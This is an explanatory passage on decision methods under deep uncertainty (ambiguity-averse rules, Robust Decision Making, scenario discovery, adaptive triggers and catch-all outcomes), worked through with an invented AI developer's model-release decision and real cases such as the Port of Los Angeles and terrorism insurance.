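A developer may know too little to name one probability but enough to rule some out. In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a milder form of maximin for this situation. The decision maker calculates the expected value of each option under every probability it considers possible, then picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest. In the two-state example, if the probability of severe harm is between 1 and 10 percent, the lowest expected values are −$10 million for open-weight release, $55 million for staged access and $0 for withholding. The developer therefore chooses staged access, although breakeven analysis could not settle this case.

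This rule still ignores every probability except the worst one for each option. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, take all of them into account. "Ambiguity" is the economists' term for not knowing the right probabilities. In their model, an option's value is:

V(a) = Σᵢ μᵢ × φ(EVᵢ(a))

EVᵢ(a) is the expected value of option *a* if the *i*th set of probabilities is correct, and μᵢ is how likely the decision maker thinks that is. The function φ represents their attitude to ambiguity. If φ is a straight line, the result is an ordinary expected value. If φ flattens as values rise, a bad expected value counts for more than an equally large good one, so the decision maker prefers options whose expected value depends less on which probabilities are right.

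Suppose the developer has two theories about misuse and thinks they are equally likely. On the first, severe harm is impossible, and on the second, it has a probability of 5 percent. Open-weight release is worth $90 million on the first theory and $40 million on the second, while staged access is worth $65 million and $60 million. A simple average favors open-weight release, which comes to $65 million, compared with $62.5 million for staged access. If φ is the logarithm and the developer converts the results back into dollars, staged access is favored, at about $62.4 million compared with $60 million for open-weight release.

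As φ bends more sharply, the result approaches Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, which Klibanoff and colleagues describe as the limiting case of infinite aversion to ambiguity. Their model separates what people believe (μ) from how much they dislike not knowing (φ), so two members of staff could find out whether they disagree about the evidence or about how cautious to be.

μ is hard to find, because a developer that can't give a probability for the harm now has to give one for each theory about that probability. Farber thinks the model fits best when we know all the possible theories but not which one is right. *Model and Predictive Uncertainty* (Denti and Pomatto, 2022) gives the model a firmer theoretical basis for cases where the decision maker believes that data can reveal the true probabilities. For a new kind of harm, those data may not exist until after the developer has released its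 model.

### Does every consistent choice imply a probability?

Bayesians object that a decision maker can't avoid probabilities. In 1954, Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose choices satisfy a set of plausible axioms acts as if they had assigned a probability to every state and were maximising expected utility, the average value they place on the outcomes. If the AI developer cares only about expected dollars, for example, withholding is the best option in the original table only if the probability of severe harm is above about 59 percent, whatever the probability of moderate harm. A developer that withholds the model under maximin is therefore acting as if severe harm were more likely than not. A Bayesian would say that the developer should not act on that probability unless it would defend it in public.

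Almost any single choice fits some probability, so we have to check whether a person's choices all fit the same one. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described a case where they often do not. One urn holds 50 black and 50 white balls, and another holds 100 black and white balls in unknown proportions. You name a colour, draw a ball from one of the urns, and win a prize if the colours match. Many people prefer the known urn whichever colour they bet on. No single probability fits both preferences, because they would have to think that fewer than half the balls in the unknown urn are black and also that fewer than half are white.

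These people break Savage's rules, but they may have a good reason, because mixing two uncertain bets can remove the uncertainty about the odds. If you toss a fair coin to decide which colour to name, your chance of winning from the unknown urn is exactly one half, whatever it contains. According to the Bayesian independence axiom, someone who is indifferent between two bets should also be indifferent between either bet and a coin toss between them. A person who dislikes unknown odds can reasonably prefer the coin toss. Gilboa and Schmeidler derived their rule from a weaker version of this axiom, so people who use it follow consistent principles, though not Savage's.

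A Bayesian can reply that the coin toss shows there was no reason to avoid betting on the unknown urn. Gilboa and Marinacci accept that treating the two colours as equally likely is tempting, but they argue that most real problems lack this symmetry. We usually know enough to reject equal probabilities but not enough to settle on one probability. To illustrate this, they entered the details of an imaginary 70-year-old smoker into five online calculators of heart disease risk and got answers ranging from 25 to 53 percent, even though heart disease is common and well studied.

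Gilboa and Marinacci's more basic reply is that Savage's axioms require people to have a probability but don't determine which one. A developer that picked 2 percent would publish the model, and one that picked 4 percent would choose staged access. Both would be consistent, even if neither had a reason for its number. Gilboa and Marinacci think it is more rational to admit having no such reason than to base an important decision on an arbitrary belief. This is a good argument against requiring a single probability, but it doesn't show that decisions should depend only on the worst case.

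A decision-maker can also accept probabilities and still give extra weight to bad outcomes. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that this kind of risk avoidance supports the precautionary principle better than a dislike of unknown odds does. A developer that reasons this way could withhold the model while believing severe harm is unlikely. It would then have to explain why avoiding a $35 million loss matters so much more than a likely gain of $50 million or $65 million.

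## Scenario analysis and Robust Decision Making, step by step

Rules such as maximin and minimax regret start from a finished list of states, and the choice can change when someone adds a state or splits one. In scenario methods, most of the effort goes into building the list. Planners describe many possible futures, look for the ones in which an option does badly, and use what they find to improve the option.

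### Narrative scenarios

A narrative scenario is a short written account of one possible future. In a common version of the method, planners agree on the decision and a date, list the forces that could affect how the decision turns out, and pick two that are both important and hard to predict. Taking two outcomes for each force gives four futures. The planners write a story for each future explaining how the world got there. They then ask how every option would do in that future and which early signs would show that it was coming.

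The AI developer might pick as its uncertainties how much skill criminals need to misuse the model and how quickly their targets can improve their defences. Open-weight release would do worst in the scenario where misuse takes little skill and defences improve slowly. If misuse instead takes a lot of skill and defences improve quickly, staged access would give up revenue and prevent very little harm. The developer can write both scenarios without assigning the harm a probability or a price.

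Planners don't rank the stories by likelihood, so people who doubt that a harm is real can discuss its consequences without conceding that it will happen. Lempert reports that this helped him and two colleagues work with staff at the Port of Los Angeles, who could consider how extreme sea-level rise would affect their terminals before saying whether they took it seriously. But four stories leave out most combinations of circumstances, and someone has to choose which four. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013) acknowledge in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* that such a small set can look arbitrary or biased.

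### Framing the decision and generating futures

RDM uses a computer model to test options in far more than four futures. A future is one complete set of assumptions for the model, and it may include an assumed probability.

The work starts with the people who have to decide. They say what they want to achieve, which options they are considering and what they are unsure about. Analysts then build or borrow a model that calculates the result of each option under any set of assumptions. A very small model is enough for the two-state version of the invented example. Let *p* again be the probability of severe harm, let *L* be its size under open-weight release in millions of dollars, and keep the assumption that staged access causes a tenth as much. The expected values are:

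- open-weight release (A): 90 − pL
- staged access (B): 65 − 0.1pL
- withholding (C): 0

Next, the analysts generate the futures. Suppose the developer thinks that *p* could be 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 percent and that *L* could be 100, 500, 1,000 or 5,000. That makes 20 futures. The table gives the lead of open-weight release over staged access in each one:

| A minus B ($ million) | L = 100 | L = 500 | L = 1,000 | L = 5,000 |
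|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| p = 1% | 24.1 | 20.5 | 16 | −20 |
| p = 2% | 23.2 | 16 | 7 | −65 |
| p = 5% | 20.5 | 2.5 | −20 | −200 |
| p = 10% | 16 | −20 | −65 | −425 |

Open-weight release does worse than staged access when *p* × *L* exceeds 27.8 (25 divided by 0.9), which happens in 7 of the 20 futures. That 35 percent share depends on the grid the developer chose, so it is not the probability that open-weight release is the worse option. Adding more small values of *p* would lower the share without any new evidence about the harm.

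With more uncertain factors, analysts cannot try every combination. Ten values for each of five factors would require 100,000 runs of the model. Instead, they often use Latin hypercube sampling, which divides the range of each factor into equal slices and draws a value from every slice.

### Finding the conditions under which an option fails

Analysts now have a long list of successes and failures, and they need a description of the failures that people can remember and discuss. They call this step scenario discovery. A statistical program searches the results for a region, defined by a few simple conditions, that contains most of the failures and little else. Two numbers measure how well a region does this:

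- coverage is the share of all failures that lie inside the region;
- density is the share of the cases inside the region that are failures.

One common program starts with a region that contains every future and repeatedly cuts off a slice in which failures are rare. Applied by hand to the developer's 20 futures, where a failure means that open-weight release does worse than staged access, the procedure could go like this:

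| Region | Cases | Failures | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All futures | 20 | 7 | 35% | 100% |
| p ≥ 1% | 16 | 7 | 44% | 100% |
| p ≥ 1%, L ≥ 500 | 12 | 7 | 58% | 100% |
| p ≥ 1%, L ≥ 1,000 | 8 | 6 | 75% | 86% |
| p ≥ 2%, L ≥ 1,000 | 6 | 5 | 83% | 71% |
| p ≥ 5%, L ≥ 1,000 | 4 | 4 | 100% | 57% |

The early cuts do not reduce coverage, because they remove only futures in which open-weight release does better. After that, the developer must trade coverage for density. Open-weight release always fails in the smallest region, but that region leaves out three of the seven failures, including a 1 percent chance of a $5 billion harm. The region with *p* of at least 1 percent and *L* of at least 1,000 includes that case, along with two futures in which open-weight release does not fail.

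Lempert adds a third measure, how easily people can understand the region, which analysts usually judge by counting its conditions. The rule "p × L is above 27.8" has perfect coverage and density here, but the developer knows it only because the model is a one-line formula. An analyst could not read such a rule directly from a model with 17 uncertain factors.

### Comparing trade-offs

Once the developer has a description of where open-weight release fails, it can ask how likely those conditions must be before staged access is the better choice. Take the region with *p* of at least 5 percent and *L* of at least 1,000, and treat all the futures inside it as equally likely, and likewise all those outside. Staged access is ahead by an average of $177.5 million inside the region, and open-weight release is ahead by an average of $8.8 million outside it. Staged access is therefore better if the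 chance of being inside the region is above:

8.8 / (8.8 + 177.5) = 4.7%

For the wider region, with *p* of at least 1 percent, the same calculation gives about 15 percent. The threshold is higher because the wider region contains milder cases, but the developer should also think the truth is more likely to lie inside it. The calculation again uses equal weighting, which has the same weaknesses here as it had as a rule for choosing from a table.

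The developer also has to define "robust". Under one of Lempert's two definitions, an option is robust if it does acceptably over a wide range of futures. If "acceptable" means no expected loss, staged access passes in all 20 futures, as does withholding, whose value is always zero. Open-weight release passes in 16. If the developer wants at least $50 million, staged access passes in 18, open-weight release in 13 and withholding in none.

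Under the other definition, a robust option gives up some of the best possible result to depend less on assumptions that may be wrong. Suppose the developer's best guess is a 1 percent chance of a $1 billion harm. Open-weight release is then worth $80 million and staged access $64 million. Staged access gives up $16 million under that best guess, but its lowest expected result across the 20 futures is $15 million, compared with −$410 million for open-weight release. Lempert places this kind of robustness between maximising expected value and minimising the maximum regret, with the decision makers choosing how far to move towards precaution.

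The last step is to revise the options. If every option fails in some important future, the developer can design a new one to deal with those conditions and test it in the same futures. People may repeat this process several times.

### Cost-benefit analysis inside RDM

Lempert keeps the cost-benefit test but applies it separately in each future. An option is satisfactory in a given future if its benefits there exceed its costs. Analysts can vary disputed values as well as disputed facts. For example, they can run the model with several monetary values for a human life and see whether the choice of value changes which options pass.

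Some consequences may have no common unit. In their 2003 book on long-term policy, Lempert and two colleagues scored sustainable development policies on income, length of life and the environment. They used four sets of weights, which differed in whether they counted the environment and whether they counted people outside the rich countries. The most robust policy under the most demanding set was also robust under the other three, so people who disagreed about the weights could still have agreed on the policy. In a study of the Colorado River, the analysts kept 26 measures separate and showed the parties the trade-offs between them under each plan.

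Lempert's main example is a study of the Port of Los Angeles that he carried out with Ryan Sriver and Klaus Keller. The port upgrades its container terminals every few decades. During an upgrade, it can protect a terminal against an extra metre or so of sea-level rise for about 1 percent of the cost of the work. If it doesn't, and flooding becomes too frequent, it may have to replace an expensive terminal early. Hardening the terminal is worthwhile if:

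C_harden < C_upgrade × Σ_τ ρ(τ) × (1 − τ/T) × e^(−dτ)

Here ρ(τ) is the probability that the port has to replace the terminal in year τ, *T* is the terminal's planned lifetime and *d* is the discount rate. The term 1 − τ/T is the share of the terminal's life that the port would lose.

The costs and the discount rate were known, and the analysts had enough past data to assign probabilities to the better understood causes of sea-level rise. They treated five other factors as deeply uncertain: when an abrupt acceleration in sea-level rise might begin, how large it might be, how much storms might worsen, how long the port would use the terminal, and how much flooding it would tolerate. They combined these factors into 500 futures. Hardening failed the cost-benefit test in about two-thirds of them, but in a few of the others it saved up to 20 times its cost.

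Using scenario discovery, the analysts found that hardening was worth its cost when the sea rose by roughly two metres by 2100, the port used the terminal for at least 50 years, and a measure of storminess increased by about 3 percent. They weighted cases equally within the group that met all three conditions and within the group that did not, and calculated that hardening could be worthwhile if the combination had a probability above 7 percent.

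The analysts asked how likely the conditions were only at this stage. Two expert assessments implied a probability of 14 to 16 percent for the sea-level condition. For hardening to be worthwhile, the other two conditions therefore needed a joint probability of at least 44 to 50 percent. (Lempert gives the joint probability as roughly 67 percent, but that is about the probability each condition would need if the two were independent and equally likely.) The port had never used a terminal for that long, and the available studies gave little support for such an increase in storminess. Lempert concludes that the port could reasonably decide against hardening this terminal. The analysts examined three other port facilities and found one where hardening might be worthwhile.

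This is breakeven analysis applied to a combination of conditions, and it has the same strength. Nobody had to agree on the probability of extreme sea-level rise, because even with the experts' figures, the case for hardening depended on two other conditions that looked unlikely. The analysis also took much more work than a single estimate. Lempert accepts that RDM may be needlessly expensive when people already understand the uncertainties well, and that it may not fit agencies whose rules call for one best estimate and one ranking. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) makes the more ambitious claim that such methods can repair relations between experts, decision makers and the public. That depends on how people react to the results, which the port study cannot show.

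### Plans with triggers for changing course

The port had to choose between acting at the next upgrade and waiting for a much more expensive opportunity. Other decision makers can act in stages, using an adaptive plan that specifies what to do now, what to monitor, what reading will trigger a change, and what the change will be.

Lempert and colleagues describe how this worked for the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water supplier in southern California. Its 2005 plan relied on using much more groundwater and recycled water, and did not consider climate change. In 2007, analysts at RAND, the policy research organisation where Lempert works, tested the plan in 200 futures. In about 120 of them, the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20 percent above the agency's estimate. The worst results came when, all at once, rainfall fell by at least 10 percent, less of it soaked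 into the ground, and climate change reduced imported water more than expected.

The analysts then kept the plan's early investments but added a trigger. Every five years the agency would compare projected supply with projected demand and take corrective action if the gap exceeded a set limit. The number of high-cost futures fell from about 120 to about 30. The agency chose this version and added some extra early investment in recycling and in storing water from wet years, which reduced the number to 25. Making all the proposed improvements at once would have eliminated nearly all the high-cost futures but would have been harder. These figures depend on the agency monitoring for decades and acting when the gap exceeds the limit.

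In the two-year version of the invented example, starting with staged access and then deciding is a plan of this kind. If monitoring always reveals a real harm, and *L* can vary, the expected values are:

- open-weight release now: 180 − pL
- staged access for both years: 130 − 0.1pL
- staged access with a trigger: 155 − 90p − 0.1pL

| Plan | Futures within $30 million of the best plan | Largest shortfall ($ million) |
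|---|---|---|
| Open-weight release now | 16 of 20 | 416 |
| Staged access for both years | 8 of 20 | 50 |
| Staged access with a trigger | 20 of 20 | 25 |

The plan with a trigger looks clearly best under the $30 million limit, but a lower limit could change that. If the developer accepted a shortfall of at most $20 million, open-weight release would still pass in 16 futures, while the plan with a trigger would pass in only 11. The remaining advantage of the plan with a trigger would be that it never falls far short.

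As in the earlier calculation, the plan with a trigger is never the best if monitoring finds a real harm only half the time. It is still within $30 million of the best plan in 18 of the 20 futures. In the other two, *p* is at least 5 percent and *L* is 5,000, and the plan falls as much as $205 million behind permanent staged access. A developer that wanted to guard against those two futures could set a stricter condition for publishing.

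*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) explains why organisations often avoid precise triggers. A trigger that goes off too easily loses credibility, which creates pressure to relax it. If it goes off too late, harm builds up unnoticed. Companies also dislike committing in advance because a written trigger limits how they can respond to competitors. Monitoring costs money every year, so it tends to become an occasional check that gives no early warning.

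### What happens to an unmeasured harm

In RDM, analysts represent an unmeasured harm as a range of values. The range may include zero, but they also test what happens if the harm is greater. The most direct example is terrorism insurance. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, insurers stopped covering commercial buildings against terrorism, and Congress agreed to compensate insurers for losses from very large attacks if they offered the coverage again. When Congress debated renewing the program in 2007, a central question was whether it would cost taxpayers money.

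The answer depended on how much a future Congress would pay owners without insurance. The Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury could not predict this, so they assumed Congress would pay nothing and found that the program would be costly. Lempert and colleagues report that RAND's analysts varied the payment from 0 to 100 percent of uninsured losses, along with 16 other factors. The program saved taxpayers money over a wide range of assumptions, and the two agencies would have reached the opposite conclusion if they had assumed almost any payment other than zero. Congress renewed the program. This account comes from the organisation that did the analysis, so its claim to have influenced the debate deserves some caution, but anyone can use the model to check how assuming zero payment changed the result.

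Using a range of harms still requires choosing its limits, and the AI developer had no data to justify stopping at $5 billion. If it had stopped at $500 million, open-weight release would have failed in only one of ten futures, and the developer might have ignored the problem. If it had extended the range to $20 billion, open-weight release would have failed in 11 of 25. Staged access would also have had an expected loss in two of those 25 futures, making withholding the best option in those two.

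The port study had the same difficulty. Lempert notes that the worst storms in the range it tested would raise the sea by about 1.6 metres, while hurricanes Ike and Katrina caused surges of up to 7 or 8 metres on the Gulf Coast. Los Angeles has different storms, so the comparison does not prove that the range was too narrow, but a terminal that fails only in a three-metre surge would have passed every test.

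Analysts can also overlook an assumption they never vary. All 20 of the developer's futures assume that staged access prevents nine-tenths of the harm. If it prevented only half, open-weight release would do worse than staged access in four futures instead of seven, and the two options would tie in three others.

If nobody puts a harm in the model, it counts as zero in every run. The port study counted only costs to the port, mainly the cost of replacing a terminal early. If flooding delayed other companies' cargo or damaged nearby homes, those losses counted as zero in all 500 futures. RDM avoids this only for harms that people name in the first step, so it matters who takes part in that step.

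### Proposals to use these methods for AI policy

RDM needs a model, and Lempert notes that this model often has to describe how actions lead to consequences more completely than a model for a conventional analysis does. The water agency's analysts could start from existing software for simulating water supplies. AI developers have no equally established tool for calculating how a release leads to harm. The invented example assumes values for *p* and *L*, but a real model would have to derive them from factors such as how many people want to misuse the system, how much skill they need and how well their targets are defended.

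Most published proposals stop before this point. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report, recommend that governments treat forecasts of when AI will match humans at most valuable work as scenarios to prepare for, as defence planners prepare for a war they consider unlikely. They point out that a forecast giving an event a 20 percent chance says little about whether a particular policy would change that chance. They also suggest triggers for revising plans that assume slow progress. One is AI systems completing software projects that take several weeks without help, and another is AI automating more than half of AI research. These triggers are specific enough to monitor, but nobody has tested in a model whether governments that waited for them would have time to respond. (Language models did most of the drafting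 of this report, under the direction of researchers who checked and revised it.)

Mengesha applies RDM more directly. AI developers' safety policies already contain triggers, mostly based on the developers' own tests of what a model can do. Mengesha objects that each policy covers one organisation and treats each hazard separately, so none includes a plan for, say, a cyberattack that disables safety controls in a biology laboratory. Mengesha proposes a public registry of scenarios in which developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would state in advance what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. They might also post a bond and lose it if they failed to act. The registry could reveal that two organisations were each relying on the other to respond. It would not show which responses work, and Mengesha presents it as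 a tentative proposal without a model.

Other exercises use people instead of a computer model. Girven describes RAND's Infinite Potential simulations as a way for officials to rehearse a crisis and find blind spots in their assumptions. Such exercises can reveal a missing option or an unexpected reaction, but a group can play through only a few futures.

The closest thing to a working model is the simulation in *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026). It searches for combinations of policies against three harms from AI in the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. Members of the public suggested the policies, such as requiring news publishers to disclose their use of AI. The 31 policies for political manipulation can be combined in about 2 billion ways, so the search uses a genetic algorithm,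 which repeatedly mixes and alters the best combinations found so far.

To test a combination, a language model rewrites three short stories about the harm as if the policies were in force. A model trained to imitate the public's ratings then judges how severe and widespread the harm is before and after. The combination's score is:

F = αM − βC + γD

*M* is the fall in perceived harm, with a weight of 0.65 on severity and 0.35 on the number of people affected. *C* is the cost of the policies, which the researchers rated themselves, and *D* is public support for them. The user chooses the weights α, β and γ. The algorithm selected a few low-cost, popular policies when all three counted equally, and many more policies when reducing harm counted most.

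Barnett and colleagues thus include harms that have no price, and they vary the weights much as Lempert varied his. But their algorithm searches for policies that score well in three fixed futures, rather than for futures in which a given policy fails, as RDM analysts do. A combination of policies could therefore score highest because it suits those three futures. The score also measures perceived harm, as estimated by a model of public opinion, and not actual harm. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge this and offer the results as a starting point for deciding which policies to study properly.

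None of these projects has produced a working RDM model of AI policy, and no other published one appears to exist as of October 2026. Someone could use existing software to build a rough model of a single release decision. It would need defensible ranges for how misuse and defences respond to a release. For a harm with no record of past cases, those ranges would again come from expert judgment.

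## Harms that nobody has yet imagined

Neither RDM nor an expected-value sum can deal directly with a harm that nobody has thought of. Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016) observe that economists who study uncertainty usually discuss possibilities that people have imagined and could give a probability. People cannot assign a probability or a range of sizes to a harm that has never occurred to them. Breakeven analysis still shows that open-weight release stops being the best choice if its unimagined harms have an expected cost more than $25 million above those of staged access, but the developer has no estimate to compare with that threshold.

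Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, call this problem "limited awareness". They count a person as unaware of a possibility if she could not take it into account without more evidence or reflection, so the term covers lapses of attention as well as ideas beyond the science of the day. In one of their examples, a conservationist deciding whether to release a moth to control prickly pear, an invasive cactus, considers only whether the moth will eat the cactus. She misses the possibility that it will eat native plants. Australia released such a moth in the 1920s and it controlled the cactus, but some other pest controls imported there caused harm.

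### Adding a catch-all outcome

The simplest remedy is to add a catch-all state to the table, meaning "something else happens". Suppose the AI developer puts the probability of severe harm at 2 percent in the two-state example, so that open-weight release is worth $70 million and staged access $63 million. It also sees a 5 percent chance that something missing from its list will happen. In that case it expects open-weight release to lose $200 million and staged access to gain $20 million. The expected values in millions of dollars are now:

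- open-weight release: 0.95 × 70 + 0.05 × (−200) = 56.5
- staged access: 0.95 × 63 + 0.05 × 20 = 60.9

Staged access has the higher expected value, although open-weight release would be better if the list were complete. Steele and Stefánsson describe the same pattern for solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere. A policy maker could prefer it in every event she can describe, reject it because of what she may have missed, and still be maximising expected value. An observer can also use a developer's choice to infer what it expects from unknown harms. If a developer with these probabilities chooses staged access, it must expect open-weight release to do at least $133 million worse in the catch-all state.

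The developer still needs a probability and a value for the catch-all. Steele and Stefánsson think people can base both on experience, since new technologies and complex decisions have often produced surprises. The policy maker might expect bad surprises because unforeseen effects of earlier technologies disrupted natural and social systems. Such experience is some evidence, but what it supports depends on which past cases count as similar, as Knight's factory owner found. A developer that compares its model with earlier software will expect milder surprises than one that compares it with industrial chemicals.

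Karni and Vierø (2014) give the catch-all a formal basis. In their theory, a person's choices reveal how likely she thinks she is to discover an unknown consequence, and what utility she assigns to consequences that she cannot imagine and may not exist. Steele and Stefánsson interpret Karni and Vierø's 2017 paper as treating that utility as a measure of how much she likes surprises in general. They object that she can also use what she knows about the decision when assigning it.

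Steele and Stefánsson use a catch-all only for what a person suspects she has left out. In their view, it cannot mean "every other way the world could be", because nobody has a complete set of possibilities from which to subtract the known ones. A person who suspects nothing has no catch-all, and her analysis still counts unimagined harms as zero. A catch-all also does not cover surprises within the states already listed. For example, "moderate harm" may include a form of harm that the developer would value quite differently if it knew about it.

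### Revising beliefs after a discovery

Suppose the developer then discovers an outcome that was missing from its list. Bayes' rule does not say how to make room for it, because the rule only moves probability among outcomes already on the list. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed a theory of how beliefs change in this situation. Steele and Stefánsson state its main rule as:

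P(A) / P(B) = P⁺(A) / P⁺(B)

One rule for revising probabilities after discovering a new outcome is to keep the ratio between the probabilities of any two old outcomes unchanged, provided that they cannot both happen and that each had a positive probability. For example, a developer might have given no harm 60 percent, moderate harm 30 percent and severe harm 10 percent. If the developer now gives the new outcome 20 percent, the old figures shrink to 48, 24 and 8 percent. The rule does not determine whether the new outcome should get 20 percent or 2 percent.

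Karni and Vierø derive their theory from assumptions about choices. One is that a person's ranking of lotteries does not change when the set of available acts changes. They apply the theory to new consequences, new acts and newly discovered links between the two. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) later extended it to discoveries that also rule out some of the old states.

Steele and Stefánsson reject the rule as a general requirement. In one of their counterexamples, your partner says she has to work late, but you see her enter your best friend's house. You conclude that they are having an affair, until someone suggests that they may be planning your surprise birthday party. The suggestion makes an affair less likely relative to an ordinary friendship, which changes the ratio between the probabilities of two possibilities you already knew about. Similarly, discovering that criminals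 could run thousands of copies of its model at once might raise the developer's probability of severe harm relative to moderate harm. Steele and Stefánsson consider it ad hoc to defend the rule by saying that "they are having an affair" means something different once you have thought of the party. They keep the rule only for discoveries that are irrelevant to the comparison between the old outcomes.

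One proposed rule applies to people who expect to become aware of new possibilities. If nothing else about them will change, their present probability for an outcome should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to have later, weighted by how likely they think each one is. Suppose the developer puts severe harm at 2 percent but expects that, after an outside review, it will be equally likely to believe 1 percent or 7 percent. Under the rule, it should already use 4 percent, which is above the 2.8 percent breakeven point and favours staged access. Someone who breaks this rule could accept a series of bets that loses money whatever happens. The rule does not apply if the person expects to reason worse later, for example because of a mind-altering drug. It also assumes that the developer can predict its later beliefs, and the 1 and 7 percent are no easier to estimate than the original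 probability.

None of these rules identifies the missing outcomes. Steele and Stefánsson suggest that scenario planning can help by widening the list of outcomes until later discoveries add detail without changing which option looks best.

### The terrorism-insurance exercise

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes converting scenarios of AI catastrophes into expected losses. One group would write detailed scenarios. Insurance underwriters, whose job is to estimate how likely and how costly losses are, would then do so for each scenario.

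Their model is an exercise in the US terrorism insurance program, whose renewal RAND analysed in 2007. The government asks insurers what they would lose in an attack that has never happened. In one scenario, a car bomb containing 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on September 19, 2023. The wind carries the caesium about 10 kilometres to the northeast. Insurers have to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and workers' medical expenses.

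This exercise covers only half of the proposal, because insurers estimate how much they would lose but not how likely the attack is. Carpenter and colleagues want both estimates, and they want writers and underwriters to repeat the process regularly. They sketch an AI scenario in which a terrorist uses a model to help make a nerve agent and exposes 5,000 passengers to it on the New York subway.

Catastrophes can be divided into three groups: those nobody has imagined, those people have imagined but that have not occurred, and those people have observed. Each round of scenario writing moves an event from the first group to the second. History would eventually reveal every possible event, but people would have to suffer each one to learn about it. Scenario writing is also meant to avoid what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the belief that nothing can be worse than the worst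 event on record.

### Two ways to estimate the loss

Carpenter and colleagues start from a standard insurance model of total losses up to time *t*:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t) = Σ Zᵢ, for i = 1 to N(t)

N(t) is the number of catastrophes so far and Zᵢ is the loss from the *i*th one. Catastrophes arrive at an average rate of λ a year, and the chance of another one does not depend on how long ago the last one happened. If ξ is the average loss, the expected loss per year is λξ. (Their full model also includes gradual changes in risk, which the scenarios ignore.)

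An analyst who uses only observed history estimates the rate as the number of events divided by the number of years, *T*, and the average loss as total losses divided by the number of events. Multiplying the two gives:

λ̂ξ̂ = (N / T) × (Σ Zᵢ / N) = Σ Zᵢ / T

If no catastrophe has happened, total losses and the estimate are both zero. The estimated variance of the rate, λ̂/T, is also zero, so the analyst would report no risk and no uncertainty about it. A record without catastrophes does not justify that confidence, just as the 300 accident-free trials did not.

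The second estimator, which Carpenter and colleagues call the process-knowable risk estimate, adds the events that people have imagined:

expected yearly loss = λ̂_O ξ̂_O + λ̂_I ξ̂_I

O stands for observed events and I for imagined ones, whose rates and losses come from the underwriters. Events that nobody has imagined still count as zero.

The following numbers are invented. Suppose the developer's choice covers one year, and its measured net benefits already include the kinds of loss on record. Writers produce three scenarios for open-weight release, and underwriters price them:

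| Scenario | Yearly rate | Loss ($ million) | Expected yearly loss ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital systems fail | 1% | 1,000 | 10 |
| Payment network fails | 0.5% | 2,400 | 12 |
| Regional power grid fails | 0.1% | 8,000 | 8 |
| Total | | | 30 |

If staged access causes a tenth as much loss, open-weight release is worth $60 million (90 − 30) and staged access $62 million (65 − 3). Open-weight release would have been $25 million ahead if the developer had used history alone, and about $5 million ahead with only the first two scenarios. The power failure therefore changes the decision, even though it has the smallest expected loss of the three scenarios. It also accounts for about 62 percent of the variance in their yearly losses, because variance depends on the square of each loss. An analyst who leaves out such events therefore underestimates both the average loss and how much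 losses could vary.

The paper is inconsistent about how to combine several scenarios of the same kind. It adds them at first, but its formula for the error of an analyst without scenarios divides by the number of rounds, which gives an average. Averaging is right if the scenarios are repeated estimates of one risk. The developer's expected loss would then be $10 million, and open-weight release would come out $16 million ahead. The table treats the scenarios as separate events, so adding them is right there, although it counts some losses twice if the scenarios overlap.

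### When the second estimate is better

Carpenter and colleagues compare their estimator with an analyst who commissions no scenarios but notices a share π of the imagined risk anyway. That analyst's estimate differs from theirs by:

(π − 1) × λ̂_I ξ̂_I

An analyst who notices a quarter of the $30 million therefore estimates a total $22.5 million lower than Carpenter and colleagues do. They call this difference a bias, but they measure it against their own estimator and not against the true risk, so it shows only that including an extra loss makes the total larger.

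The larger total is closer to the truth only if the underwriters don't overestimate the loss by too much. Call their estimate *m* and the true expected loss from the same scenarios μ. Leaving the scenarios out produces an error of μ and including them produces an error of |*m* − μ|, so including them is better only if *m* is less than 2μ. In the invented example, the $30 million estimate is better than zero if the true figure is above $15 million. If the underwriters had exaggerated threefold, the true figure would be $10 million, and an estimate from history alone would be closer to the truth and lead the developer to the better choice. To improve on an analyst who already notices a quarter of the risk, *m* has to be below 1.75μ.

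Carpenter and colleagues allow for mistakes by underwriters, but assume that these average out to zero and are unrelated to the size of the true loss. Such mistakes make the estimate less precise but don't bias it. This assumption excludes the most obvious worry, that underwriters might consistently overestimate frightening events.

In the model, scenarios help most in the early rounds, and when the other analyst notices little and learns slowly. (The printed formula for that analyst's learning does not begin at the stated starting value and contradicts part of this result. Replacing the starting value in the formula with the maximum minus the starting value fixes both problems.) Another round is worthwhile if it costs less than the combined worth of better estimates, any new ways to prevent harm, and the option value it creates.

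Prevention may be the most dependable benefit, because it does not require an accurate probability. Carpenter and colleagues want stories to include at least one action that would have prevented the catastrophe. In the subway case, an AI company could watch for requests like the terrorist's, and security agencies could then check laboratories for the materials.

### Keeping writers and underwriters apart

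Carpenter and colleagues want one group to write the stories and another, the underwriters, to estimate the probabilities, so that the underwriters can approach each story sceptically. An underwriter can give a rate close to zero to a global catastrophe that an ordinary reader may find plausible. But if a writer makes a catastrophe ten times larger, the underwriters have to cut its rate by more than a factor of ten to bring the expected loss below what it was.

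This works only if the underwriters are calmer than the writers. Carpenter and colleagues also consider anxious underwriters, whose inflated estimates could lead a regulator to delay or ban AI when the true risk would not justify it. In that case, an analyst who ignored the scenarios might do better. This example contradicts their later claim that even biased speculation is better than none if it keeps producing new scenarios.

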